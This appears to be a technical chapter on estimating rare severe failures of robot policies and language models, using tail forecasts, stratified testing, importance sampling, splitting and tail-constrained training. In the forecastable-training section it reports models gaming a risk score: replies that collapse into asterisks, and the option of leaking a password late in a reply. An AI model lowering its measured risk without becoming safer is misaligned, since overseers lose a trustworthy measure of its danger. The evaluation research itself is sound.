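Developers of language models have a similar problem, because a model receives far more prompts in use than in testing. Jones and colleagues designed their forecasts, which extend a line through the ten highest risk scores, for this situation. A model's replies to the same prompt vary, so a prompt that has produced only harmless replies may still have a small probability p of producing a harmful one. The researchers convert p to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p, and assume that the highest scores follow

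ln P(score > ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

where a is negative. The forecast is the score on this line that one prompt in n should exceed, where n is the number of prompts in deployment.

For example, suppose that one prompt in 100 has a p of at least 1 in 10,000, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 1 in 1,000. −ln p then falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. On a straight line, it falls by a quarter again with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, to 5.2 and then 3.9. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts should therefore have a p of about 2%.

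Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. From at most 1,000 test prompts, they forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Across all settings, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A normal distribution fitted to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. Some errors were large, since the average was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50.

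The forecasts were also used to choose which of two models would find the riskiest prompt for a given budget. They picked the right model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that was more often the right choice. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

Jones and colleagues warn that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail. In their experiments, a single model wrote all the prompts on a given topic, so the test set probably missed fewer kinds of prompt than it would in real use.

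*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable predictions for unseen queries, but its test was even less likely to miss a kind of query. The paper used 25 paraphrases of each of 309 original queries, 7,725 in total, and predicted the risk of 70% of them from a random 30%. If the split was over individual paraphrases, the chance that a given original had no paraphrases in the 30% was only about 1 in 7,500.

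### Noise, curvature and missing situations

Schwarzer and Niekum analyzed why these forecasts go wrong. For the highest score in deployment, they showed that, apart from a remainder that is small for some tails,

forecast − actual highest score ≈ noise + curvature − missing situations.

The noise term remains even if the tail is exactly straight, because the highest test scores vary by chance. The distribution of this noise differs between models only in the scale of the tail. When the line is fitted to ten scores, the noise makes forecasts too high on average. If the deployment is 100 times the size of the test, the average forecast equals the expected worst score in a deployment 4.6 times as large as the actual one.

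Curvature can push the forecast either way, making it too low for tails heavier than exponential and too high for lighter ones.

The missing-situations term applies when a rare kind of input appears in deployment but not in the test. It equals the amount by which the highest score from the rare kind exceeds the highest score from the common kinds, so it can only make the forecast too low. If the rare kind makes up a share ε of all inputs, the chance that M test inputs contain none and N deployment inputs contain at least one is

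(1 − ε)^M × (1 − (1 − ε)^N).

For the ring layout, this is again 67%, because a deployment of 50,000 episodes is almost certain to include it.

Fitting a generalized Pareto distribution can reduce the curvature error, but not the error caused by a rare kind of input missing from the test, because the fit uses the same test scores. Adjusting the forecast by a fixed formula does not solve this problem either, because the forecast is the same whether the missing inputs turn out to be harmless or disastrous in deployment.

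The eleven language models whose risk on toxic user prompts was underestimated had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. Each forecast used only 44 test prompts to predict the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For every model, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the true highest probability was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

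These are the worst results for each model, from a very small test, and they do not separate the effect of missing kinds of prompt from that of curvature. The error can also change direction. For one of the eleven models, Schwarzer and Niekum used a similar score to forecast deployments ten times the size of the test. The forecasts were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000, and clearly too high with 25,000. Real prompts therefore do not always make the forecast too low, but an evaluator can't assume that it will be too high, which is the safer error.

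### Training a policy to be forecastable

Schwarzer and Niekum's grid-crossing agent is closer to the robot task. It has ten steps to reach a goal on an eight-by-eight grid. Most layouts have no traps, but about 0.15% have traps in roughly three-quarters of their cells. The risk score is the agent's regret, the gap between the best possible return on a layout and the agent's expected return. With 96 test layouts and 1,920 deployment layouts, there is about an 82% chance that only the deployment set contains trap layouts.

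Instead of changing the forecasting method, they trained the policy to make its forecasts accurate:

1. Split a set of 2,016 layouts at random into test and deployment sets of these sizes.
2. Fit a line to the ten highest regrets in the test set and forecast the highest regrets in the deployment set.
3. Adjust the policy to reduce the squared forecast error, using only the parts of the adjustment that would lower a regret.
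4. Repeat with new random splits.

The restriction in step 3 discourages the policy from becoming more predictable by becoming worse. On new layouts, the squared error fell 14-fold, so the error itself fell almost fourfold. The policy's average return also rose by 27%, and its worst regret fell by more than two thirds.

However, ordinary training to maximize return reduced the squared error 15-fold. The new objective did better only after a linear correction to both sets of forecasts. It then reduced the error 52-fold, compared with 26-fold for ordinary training.

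The method also depends on having dangerous layouts to train on. The 20 training sets would have contained about 62 trap layouts in total, so the policy had already encountered the kind that the small test sets usually missed. Evaluators can deliberately include a dangerous layout in training only if they know about it, and then they could also test the policy on it directly. Schwarzer and Niekum expect their method to be most useful when an operator needs repeated forecasts from small test sets.

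Schwarzer and Niekum also raise the objection that training a model on a risk score can make the score a worse measure of risk, because the model may learn to lower its score without becoming safer. In their first training runs on the toxic prompts, both the measured risk and the forecast error fell, but the models stopped giving usable replies. Most of the replies that Schwarzer and Niekum checked were strings of asterisks, and they do not count these runs as evidence for the method.

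Researchers checked for this problem in a password game, where a language model has to keep a password secret from users who try to extract it. The score was the probability that the reply begins with the password, so a model could lower its score by revealing the password later in the reply. The researchers therefore sampled 8,064 longer replies from each version of a four-billion-parameter model and searched the whole text. The original model revealed the password in 388 replies, including 170 where it appeared only after the beginning. The model trained to be forecastable revealed it in none of its replies, and neither did one trained directly to lower the risk.

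If the 8,064 replies were independent, the counting bound would limit the rate of leaks to about 1 in 2,700. The true limit is weaker because the sample included four replies to each prompt. The check also does not cover the gridworld. A policy there can lower its regret only by earning more reward, so the score is harder to game, but it still does not measure harm that the reward leaves out.

### When deployment differs from the test

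In the running example, test and deployment episodes came from the same distribution, and the test missed the ring layout by chance. The counting bound applies only to the distribution that was tested, so it can also fail if the distribution changes in deployment. Suppose the ring layout occurs once in 5,000 test episodes but once in 100 episodes at the warehouse where the robot will work. The deployment would then have about 500 severe violations from this layout alone, compared with the 75 that the counting bound allowed.

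An evaluator can adjust the bound for limited differences between the test and deployment. If no situation is more than ρ times as common in deployment as in the test, the rate of severe violations is at most ρ times the test rate. With ρ = 3, the counting bound becomes 1 in 223. In the warehouse example, ρ is at least 50, so the bound rises to at least 7.5%, which is valid but of little use. No finite ρ is large enough if deployment includes a situation that the test could never produce.

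An evaluation can miss dangerous situations even when test and deployment conditions are similar overall. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by two standard measures and still have very different highest scores in a large enough deployment. In their example, a very risky kind of input has a 2/N share of the deployment distribution. This share is too small to affect the overall comparison, but a deployment of N inputs would contain two such inputs on average.

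In the password game, they also took the test prompts only from the mildest family and the deployment prompts from the others. The average squared error in forecasting the highest leak probability rose from 3.1 to 13.8, which means a typical forecast went from being wrong by a factor of about 60 to about 5,000. The forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases.

Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past use or a small trial deployment. This is also reasonable for robots, since logs from the actual site could be used to count how often each layout occurs. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that conditions can change later and that attackers can adapt to a model, but they did not study such changes.

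A failure rate should therefore come with a description of how the evaluator generated the test inputs. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often language models give extremely long or repetitive replies. They generated prompts by using a second model to convert random numbers into words, and the estimates varied substantially depending on which second model they used. They caution that the results are reference measures for comparing models and do not estimate how often the behavior occurs in real use.

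### Testing and reporting by type of situation

Stratified testing reduces the risk of missing a known type of situation. Before the test, the evaluator divides the possible situations into types and runs a set number of episodes of each. If type j makes up a share w_j of the deployment and has a severe violation with probability p_j, the overall rate is

P(severe violation) = Σ w_j p_j.

In the running example, the ring layout would appear on average 100 times in 500,000 ordinary test episodes, so 100 episodes that all use it provide as many encounters. All 100 would have a cost of 900, and the evaluator would know that this layout adds a severe violation about once in 5,000 ordinary episodes. If the policy had instead handled all 100 safely, its failure rate on the layout would be at most 3% with 95% confidence. The layout would then add at most one severe violation in about 170,000 ordinary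 episodes.

Estimating the weights in simulation can take little compute, because the evaluator can generate layouts without running the policy. A million layouts would contain about 200 rings, enough to estimate their share with a relative standard error of 7%. For a real site, the evaluator has to estimate the weights from logs or observation, and they are usually less certain.

The evaluator can also fit a separate tail to each type that has enough high costs. The probability of a cost above *a* is the weighted sum of the fitted probabilities. The ring layout needs no fitted tail, because its cost is always 900. Adding its rate of 1 in 5,000 to the 1 in 8,600 from the ordinary layouts gives the correct total of about 1 in 3,200.

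Hydrologists fit each type of flood separately because snowmelt, short downpours and long rain can cause very different floods. Fischer (2021), in *Comparison of annual maximum series and flood-type-differentiated mixture models*, simulated records with five types of flood and compared separate generalized Pareto fits with fits that ignored the types. The separate fits were preferable when there were many floods per year or the types had very different tails, despite needing more parameters. The comparison somewhat favored the separate fits, because Fischer simulated the floods from the same model that was being fitted and gave that model the true probability of staying below each type's threshold.

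However, dividing the data makes each estimate less precise. If the 100 excesses in the running example were spread evenly over five types, the standard error of ξ for each type would rise from 0.11 to about 0.25. Separate fits are therefore worthwhile only if there is good reason to think the tails differ, such as a different physical cause.

For a robot that runs without resets, the evaluator can add rates per unit of time instead. *Generalizations of Langbein's Formula under Non-Stationarity, Mixed Populations, and Over- or Under-Dispersion* (2025) shows that the rates from different causes add up if the causes act independently and each event has only one cause. A robot that averages two severe violations a year from crowded aisles and one from sensor faults averages three a year in total.

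Stratified testing covers only the types of episode that someone has thought of, so the test should also include a large random sample of ordinary episodes. If the evaluator labels these by type, the chance that the next episode is of an unseen type is about the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of episodes. I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. With 12 such types in 2,000 episodes, the chance is about 0.6%. The estimate depends on how finely the evaluator defines the types, and it does not indicate whether the unseen types are dangerous. An active search for failures can find some of the unseen types.

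The final report should list which types the test covered and which it did not. For the running example, a test of 1,900 ordinary episodes and 100 with the ring layout might give the following table.

| Type of situation | Share of deployment | Test episodes | Severe violations in test | Severe violations in 50,000 deployment episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary layouts | 99.98% | 1,900 | 0 | At most 79 expected, with 95% confidence |
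| Ring of hazard zones | 0.02% | 100 | 100 | About 10 expected |
| Wet floor | Unknown | 0 | Not tested | No estimate |

Running 100 of the 2,000 episodes in the ring layout raises the limit for ordinary layouts only from 75 to 79. In return, the operator learns about a specific failure that engineers may be able to fix, and knows to keep the robot off wet floors until someone has tested it there.

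## Searching for failures and correcting for the search

Unlike stratified testing, importance sampling needs no list of situation types. The evaluator draws starting conditions from a distribution that favors danger and then corrects the result for the extra danger. In the robot task, a starting condition x is the layout of the floor. If h(x) is the probability of x in ordinary episodes and g(x) is its probability in the test, the steps are:

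1. Choose g so that dangerous starting conditions come up more often than under h.
2. Draw n starting conditions from g and run one episode from each.
3. Give each episode the weight w(x) = h(x)/g(x).
4. Add up the weights of the episodes with a severe violation and divide by n.

For example, suppose that 1% of layouts are crowded, and that the policy has a severe violation in one of every 100 episodes on crowded layouts and one of every million episodes on the rest. The true rate is about 0.000101, or 1 in 9,900, so an ordinary test of 2,000 episodes would contain 0.2 severe violations on average. The evaluator instead draws crowded layouts half the time.

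| | Crowded layouts | Other layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ordinary episodes | 1% | 99% |
| Share of test episodes | 50% | 50% |
| Weight | 0.02 | 1.98 |
| Expected severe violations in 2,000 test episodes | 10 | 0.001 |
| Expected contribution to the estimate | 0.0001 | 0.00000099 |

The two contributions add up to the true rate. This holds for any g, because if f(x) is the probability of a severe violation from x, the expected value of the estimate is

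Σ g(x) × (h(x)/g(x)) × f(x) = Σ h(x) f(x) = p.

The sampling probability cancels, so the estimate is unbiased as long as g is above zero wherever a severe violation can occur. In the example, the standard error is 44% of the true rate, compared with 222% for an ordinary test of the same length. Ordinary testing would need about 26 times as many episodes to reach the same precision.

### How strongly to favor danger

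The variance of the estimate, (Σ h(x)² f(x)/g(x) − p²)/n, does depend on g and is smallest when g(x) is proportional to h(x)√f(x). The square root appears because a yes/no result with a small probability f has a standard deviation of about √f, and the best test runs more episodes where the results vary more. In the example, √f is 0.1 on crowded layouts and 0.001 on the others. Crowded layouts are 99 times rarer, but their √f is 100 times larger, so splitting the episodes evenly between the two groups is almost optimal.

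Sampling in proportion to the danger itself, h(x)f(x), would give the same variance as ordinary testing. About 99% of the test layouts would be crowded, and the test would contain about 20 severe violations instead of ten, but a violation on any other layout would have a weight of about 101, which would offset the benefit of the extra violations. The variance would also be unchanged for any other policy that can fail from every starting condition.

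In the textbook case, the starting condition fully determines the outcome, so f is always 0 or 1, the square root makes no difference, and the ideal test contains only failures. If instead every starting condition is equally dangerous and failures come from chance events later in the episode, the best g is h itself and there is nothing to gain.

### A failure predictor learned from weaker agents

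An evaluator doesn't know f in advance, and a reliable policy fails too rarely for anyone to learn f from its own failures. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) instead estimated f from earlier versions of the same agent in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, the founding study of this approach for trained agents. Agents fail far more often during training, partly because they are less skilled and partly because some of them add random noise to their actions to explore. The researchers trained a network on these old episodes to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition, the stage of training and the amount of noise, which required no new episodes.

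The predictor was tested on a simulated car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell over. The starting condition was the shape of the track for the car and the initial standing pose for the humanoid. After just under 300,000 episodes of training, the humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes in the median case. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, an evaluator would need to run about 330,000 random episodes, more than the agent was trained on.

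To search for failures, the program drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted danger, and repeated this until the agent failed. To estimate the failure rate, it drew random starting conditions, kept each with probability √f(x), using the predicted f, and ran the agent only on those it kept. The weights are then proportional to 1/√f(x). The program found the constant of proportionality by averaging √f(x) over many random starting conditions, without running the agent.

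| | Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find one failure, with predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Episodes to estimate the rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes to estimate the rate, with predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The search figures are medians over five agents, and the median savings were 198-fold for the car and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. For the humanoid, the expected search time fell from 77 hours to six minutes, or 76 minutes including training the predictor. The rate figures are the numbers of episodes needed to get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. The predictor saved much less here, reducing the number of episodes by factors of about 14 and 34.

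These estimates are credible because Uesato and colleagues compared them with the results of 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million random humanoid episodes. They argue that the estimates' accuracy also shows the predictor did not overlook any important kind of failure, since overlooked failures would have appeared rarely and with huge weights, making the estimates erratic. Their argument is reasonable for these two tasks, but an evaluator who needs importance sampling will not have 20 million random episodes for comparison.

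The method relies on weaker agents failing in situations similar to those where the final agent fails. It doesn't matter if they fail 1,000 times as often, because multiplying every predicted probability by the same constant leaves g unchanged. However, if the final agent has a failure that its predecessors never had, the predictor can't learn about it from their episodes. The humanoid's predictor partly guarded against this by assigning a higher probability of failure to poses unlike any in its training data.

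*Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) describes a similar method as common in engineering, where a fast approximation of a slow simulator guides the choice of g.

### Finding a failure and estimating a rate

Finding failures and estimating their rate require different samples. If f were known, the fastest search would run the most dangerous starting condition repeatedly. Those runs would provide almost no information about the overall failure rate, because they would leave every other way of failing untested. The humanoid's figure of 33 episodes per failure likewise measures how well the search worked, and reading it as a failure rate would overstate the true rate by a factor of more than 3,000.

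One failure is enough to prove that the policy can fail, and engineers can replay it to look for the cause. A search that finds no failures proves much less. Uesato and colleagues also tried a simple search that reran the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. It found humanoid failures in a median of 10,000 episodes, but it found none for one of the five humanoids, even though that agent failed from other poses. The agent had apparently learned to handle the cases it had trained on without becoming safe in general.

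The counting bound requires episodes drawn from the deployment distribution, so a search that finds no failures does not justify it. An operator may need only the search to decide whether to fix a policy, but needs the failure rate to decide whether the risk over 50,000 episodes is acceptable.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting, which dates from 1951, reaches a rare event through a chain of less rare ones. It needs a graded score but no failure predictor. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) writes the probability as a product over rising levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K, the last of which defines failure:

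P(score ≥ L_K) = P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂, given score ≥ L₁) × … × P(score ≥ L_K, given score ≥ L_(K−1)).

In the robot task, the evaluator could run 1,000 episodes and save the simulator's state whenever the running cost passes 100. The next 1,000 runs start from randomly chosen saved states, and the evaluator saves the state whenever the cost passes 200, and so on up to 600. If the curve fitted to the running example is right, the share of runs that pass each threshold would be as follows.

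| Cost level | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that pass it | 5% | 21% | 26% | 31% | 35% | 39% |

Their product is about 1 in 8,700. If all the runs were independent, the standard error would be about 18% after 6,000 runs, most of them shorter than a full episode. Ordinary testing would need about 277,000 episodes to reach the same standard error. The real error from splitting would be larger than 18%, because the 1,000 runs in the second stage share only about 50 histories. Splitting still has an important advantage over a fitted tail, because it runs the policy at costs above 450 and so requires no assumption about how the tail continues.

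*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) applies this to simulated driving. The method discards the runs that have not come close enough to a violation to cross the current level, copies the others up to the moment they first crossed it, and simulates a new continuation of each copy. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) describes a version that does not need levels fixed in advance, because it discards a set fraction of the runs at each stage and the scores determine the next level.

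Copies are useful only if they can turn out differently. If the policy always takes its mean action and the simulator adds no randomness, every copy will repeat the original, and the evaluator has to vary the starting conditions instead. The score must also rise as a run approaches failure. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that the classical method depends on a handcrafted score. Total cost would work poorly for collisions, for example, because a violent collision can raise it sharply without any intermediate values.

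Splitting can also miss a rare layout. The ring of hazard zones, which occurs once in 5,000 episodes, has an 82% chance of being absent from the first 1,000. If it is absent, all later runs will be copies of episodes on other layouts.

### Tail-Influence Sampling

If a simulator can start from any state, the evaluator can also choose which steps to simulate. In *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (September 2026), Bourigault, Ji and colleagues study how to divide a fixed number of simulated steps among pairs of state and action. They estimate the average return in the worst 10% of episodes, which is CVaR computed on returns instead of costs.

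The method begins with a pilot that simulates every pair equally often and builds a rough model of the task. From this model, it calculates how much the random outcome of each pair changes the final CVaR estimate. If σ_j is the standard deviation of that effect for pair j, and n_j is the number of steps spent on it, the mean squared error is approximately

Σ σ_j²/n_j.

The error is smallest when each n_j is proportional to σ_j. A pair with a predictable outcome therefore gets few steps even if the policy visits it constantly, and a rarely visited pair gets many if it determines how bad an episode becomes. A small share of the steps is split equally among all pairs in case the pilot estimates are wrong.

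On CliffWalking, a small grid where the agent can slip off a cliff, the method's mean squared error was 76% lower than with complete episodes at the same number of simulated steps. It was 41% lower than when the steps were divided according to how often the policy visits each pair. The method needed between a third and just under half of the steps that complete episodes needed to reach the same accuracy.

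The method can also do worse than an even split. In a test with ten equally influential pairs, its squared error was 4.3 to 5.4 times as large, because the pilot used up part of the budget and misjudged the influences. When one pair had all the influence, the error was 0.16 to 0.22 times that of an even split. A short pilot can also miss a rare bad outcome. This happened when Bourigault and colleagues applied the method to language models that repeatedly review their own answers, and the method did worse than an even split for two of the six models. A more cautious version, which averages the calculated shares with shares based on visits, had less than a tenth of the squared error of an even split for all six models.

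For very rare violations, CVaR may be the wrong target. Bourigault and colleagues prove that if fewer than 10% of episodes fall short of the best possible return, the average return of the worst 10% depends only on the mean. For costs, this means that if fewer than 10% of episodes have any cost, CVaR(0.1) is exactly ten times the mean cost. A test designed around the tail then has no advantage over one designed around the mean. Their theory also assumes finitely many states and actions, so it does not directly cover a robot with continuous sensor readings.

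### Failures that the search misses

Importance sampling is unbiased, but a single test can still be badly wrong. Suppose we add the ring layout to the example with crowded layouts, which raises the true rate to about 1 in 3,300. The evaluator's predictor rates rings as harmless, so the test draws them only once in 100,000 episodes, 20 times less often than they occur.

In 98% of tests, no ring episode appears. The estimate is then typically 1 in 10,000, with an upper 95% limit of about 1 in 6,600, which is half the true rate. In the other 2%, one ring episode with a weight of 20 raises the estimate to about 1 in 100, more than 30 times the true rate. The estimates are correct on average, but no single test gives a good one. An ordinary test of 2,000 episodes would have had a 33% chance of including the ring, compared with 2% here.

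*Black-Box Rare-Event Simulation for Safety Testing of AI Agents* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is an overview whose central concern is how subtle such underestimates can be. It reviews splitting and the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly adjusts g toward the worst episodes found so far, and concludes that these methods often work well in practice but have theoretical limitations. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) warns that standard diagnostic checks may not reveal such errors. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which studies failures of language models, notes that an estimate can collapse even as the test produces more failures, if those are not the failures the original model would mostly have.

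One response is to estimate an upper bound on the failure rate instead of the rate. In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020), Arief and colleagues train a classifier to identify a region of starting conditions that contains every failure, along with some harmless cases. They then use importance sampling to estimate the probability of that region. A poor classifier makes the bound too high but still valid. The sampling targets the most likely failure in each part of the region, called a dominating point, so that the test does not concentrate on one kind of failure.

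However, the classifier is guaranteed to miss no failures only if increasing any input variable never turns a failure into a success. This might hold for the speed of an approaching car and the slipperiness of the road, but it is unlikely to hold for the positions of eight hazard zones, since moving a zone closer to the robot's path could make the robot take a safer detour.

A defensive mixture, which draws some test episodes from the ordinary distribution and the rest from the search, does not require this condition. If half are ordinary, no weight can exceed 2, and the variance is at most about twice that of the search alone. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses such a mixture to bound the weights, which is necessary for a rigorous confidence limit. In the ring example, 1,000 of the 2,000 episodes would be ordinary, and 18% of tests would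 include a ring. The other 82% would still give too low an estimate. The evaluator should therefore also report the counting bound from the ordinary half, which is 1 in 334 if those 1,000 episodes contain no severe violation.

Uesato and colleagues suggest running an ordinary test alongside the search and using the ordinary test's result if it includes at least several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it provides no check in the most important cases, when the ordinary test includes no failures and the evaluator has to rely on the search.

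### Large weights

A few large weights can dominate an estimate even if the search misses nothing. In the example without rings, a test has a 0.1% chance of including a severe violation on an uncrowded layout. One such episode would have a weight of 1.98, as much as 99 violations on crowded layouts combined, and would make the estimate about 11 times too high. To detect this problem, one can compute the effective number of violations, (Σw)²/Σw², where both sums are over the episodes with a severe violation. For ten violations on crowded layouts and one elsewhere, it is about 1.2, so the estimate is hardly more reliable than one based on a single failure.

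With continuous inputs, the variance can even be infinite. If an input such as sensor noise is normally distributed and the evaluator samples it from a normal distribution with less than 0.7 times the original standard deviation, the weights grow so fast in the far tail that the estimated frequency of failures there has infinite variance, however many episodes are run. Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, restrict the choice of g to rule this out, but caution that a finite variance doesn't guarantee a stable estimate from a limited number of episodes.

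The problem is worse if the evaluator changes the probabilities of events during an episode as well as the starting conditions, because the weights of all the steps multiply. Over 1,000 steps, a weight of 1.01 per step gives a total weight of about 21,000, and a weight of 0.99 gives about 0.00004. It is usually safer to change only the starting conditions, or a few random events that matter.

### What the evaluator has to control

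All of these methods require more control than ordinary testing. For importance sampling, the evaluator must be able to choose the starting conditions and know their ordinary probabilities. For a real warehouse, those probabilities are only estimates, and if the evaluator assumes a dangerous layout is half as common as it really is, its contribution to the estimated failure rate will also be half what it should be. Splitting and Tail-Influence Sampling also require restarting from the middle of an episode, which is easy in many simulators but rarely possible with a physical robot.

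Needing fewer test episodes would be most valuable on real hardware. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports a failure rate of about 3.6 in 10,000 for a policy controlling a four-legged robot. At that rate, ordinary testing would need about 2,800 episodes per failure and 280,000 to collect 100. But Schwarzer and Niekum point out that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous. The test with crowded layouts produces ten severe violations where an ordinary test would usually produce none, and on a physical robot each would be a real accident.

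## Policies trained or selected for a small tail

Developers can also train a policy to have a small tail by limiting a quantile, the CVaR or the variance of the cost instead of only its mean. These methods must re-estimate the tail at every update, usually from far fewer episodes than an evaluator would run. The resulting policy may well be safer, but the estimates made during training are weak evidence of how safe it is.

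### Extreme Value Policy Optimization

Extreme Value Policy Optimization (EVO), which Gao and colleagues presented at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, puts peaks over threshold inside the training loop. It builds on CPO, which constrains the mean cost and limits how far each update can move the policy. Each EVO update has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and take its mean cost as the threshold u.
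2. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the excesses over u by maximum likelihood.
3. Use the fit to calculate a higher cost, the risk boundary, that only a chosen share of episodes should exceed.
4. Change the policy to raise the return while keeping the risk boundary within the budget d.

If k of n episodes exceed u, and ν is the share of all episodes that should fall between u and the risk boundary, the constraint is

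u + (σ/ξ)((1 − νn/k)^(−ξ) − 1) ≤ d.

For example, suppose that the mean cost is 10, that 40% of episodes exceed it, and that the fit gives σ = 8 and ξ = 0.1. With ν = 0.3, the risk boundary is the cost that 10% of episodes should exceed, which is 10 + 80 × (0.25^(−0.1) − 1), or about 21.9. A budget of 25 therefore leaves a margin of about 3, compared with 15 under the mean constraint. The constraint limits how often costs exceed the budget, but it limits how far they exceed it only through the influence of the largest costs on the fit.

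Extreme episodes are scarce, so EVO replays steps with unusually high costs or rewards more often. A step's priority is the sum of its quantile levels in two fitted tails, one for cost and one for reward. A step at the far end of both tails has a priority of 2, compared with 1 for a step in the middle of both.

EVO also includes costs recorded under earlier policies in the fit. It multiplies each old cost by the current policy's probability of the recorded action, divided by the old policy's probability of that action. This is a doubtful use of importance sampling, which should change an observation's weight, not its value. Changing the value distorts the tail, even if it preserves the mean. For example, if the current policy is twice as likely to take the action, an episode with a cost of 100 should count as two such episodes, but EVO enters it as one episode with a cost of 200.

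Gao and colleagues trained EVO and four other algorithms on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with six seeds and ten million steps per run. In their learning curves, EVO's average cost fell below 25 on the navigation tasks and stayed there, while CPO exceeded the budget on the task with eight hazards. They divided each algorithm's average return during training by the share of training episodes that violated the constraint, plus a small constant, and rescaled the results so that the five scores for each task sum to about 1.

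| Task | EVO | Best other algorithm | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-shaped robot, eight hazards | 0.275 | 0.192 | 0.175 |
| Car-shaped robot, eight hazards | 0.267 | 0.212 | 0.169 |
| Four-legged runner | 0.250 | 0.245 | 0.132 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.233 | 0.231 | 0.166 |
| Swimmer | 0.213 | 0.214 | 0.159 |

EVO had the highest score on seven of the eight tasks, by a clear margin in navigation and a very small one on most running tasks. Replacing the fitted constraint with a fixed quantile kept costs within budget but lowered the return. These results are decent evidence that EVO balances return against violations well during training, but they provide little evidence about severe violations, because an episode with a cost of 26 counts the same as one with a cost of 900.

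### What EVO's threshold and guarantee cover

The theorem behind the generalized Pareto distribution applies to thresholds near the highest possible cost, and the mean is far below that. A threshold at the mean has the same weakness as the threshold of 20 in the running example, because many of the excesses come from ordinary episodes.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the fit can be poor when the threshold is too low, and suggest transforming the costs to widen the gap between ordinary and extreme ones. They also show that the generalized Pareto distribution fits their training data better than a normal distribution does. But they measure fit with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative probabilities. A curve that gives zero probability to an event with a true probability of 1 in 1,000 is wrong by only 0.001 at that point,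 which hardly affects the statistic.

The fits also use only about 20 samples. Even if all 20 exceeded the threshold, the standard error of ξ would be about 0.25, enough to leave its sign in doubt. EVO discounts costs, so an episode has a total cost of less than 1 even if the robot spends the whole second half in a hazard zone.

EVO's main theorem states that the expected cost after an update is at most

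d − (fitted margin) + (error from the update),

where the fitted margin is the gap between u and the risk boundary, and the error grows with the size of the policy change. If the margin is at least as large as the error, the expected cost stays within budget. Gao and colleagues call this "zero violation", but it is a statement about the mean, and single episodes can still cost any amount. The proof uses only the size of the margin, so a fixed margin of the same size would give the same guarantee without any tail fit. A further theorem does bound the probability of exceeding the budget, but only by assuming that the fitted curve describes all costs from zero upward.

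The tail constraint can also weaken or disappear during training. EVO raises ν when the mean cost is above d and lowers it when the mean is below d. Each update therefore weakens the tail constraint on a policy with a mean cost of 20 and an occasional cost of 900. If ν reaches zero, the constraint becomes u ≤ d, which is the ordinary limit on the mean.

Chemingui and colleagues doubt that any tail fit can be reliable during training, because the policy keeps changing, its episodes are correlated, and rules for ending episodes or clipping costs create artificial clusters. Their method, SteinGate, instead compares recent costs with a reference distribution that the designer considers safe. It optimizes for reward while the two are close enough and otherwise only reduces cost. But it first clips every cost at the budget, so it cannot distinguish a small excess from a severe one.

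### Other ways to aim at the tail

WCSAC, from 2021, assumes that future costs are normally distributed instead of fitting the tail. It estimates the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes as the mean plus 1.75 standard deviations. For the earlier policy with one severe violation in 1,000 episodes, this gives 66, which is too cautious because the true CVaR(0.1) is 19.9. For the worst 0.1%, the multiplier is 3.37 and the estimate is 116, which is far too optimistic because the true value is 1,000.

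Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, choose the threshold more carefully than EVO does. Their method minimizes the CVaR of the total cost, in one test over the worst 0.2% of outcomes. At that level, direct averaging would use only four of the 2,000 episodes in each update. Their method instead tests 20 thresholds between the 79th and 98th percentiles and fits the tail above one that passes, or uses direct averaging if none does. It found the best policy faster than direct averaging, especially with heavy tails, but the simulated costs followed an exact generalized Pareto distribution, which is the most favorable case for the method. In a more realistic test on hedging a financial option, it again beat direct averaging, though neither method settled on the best hedge.

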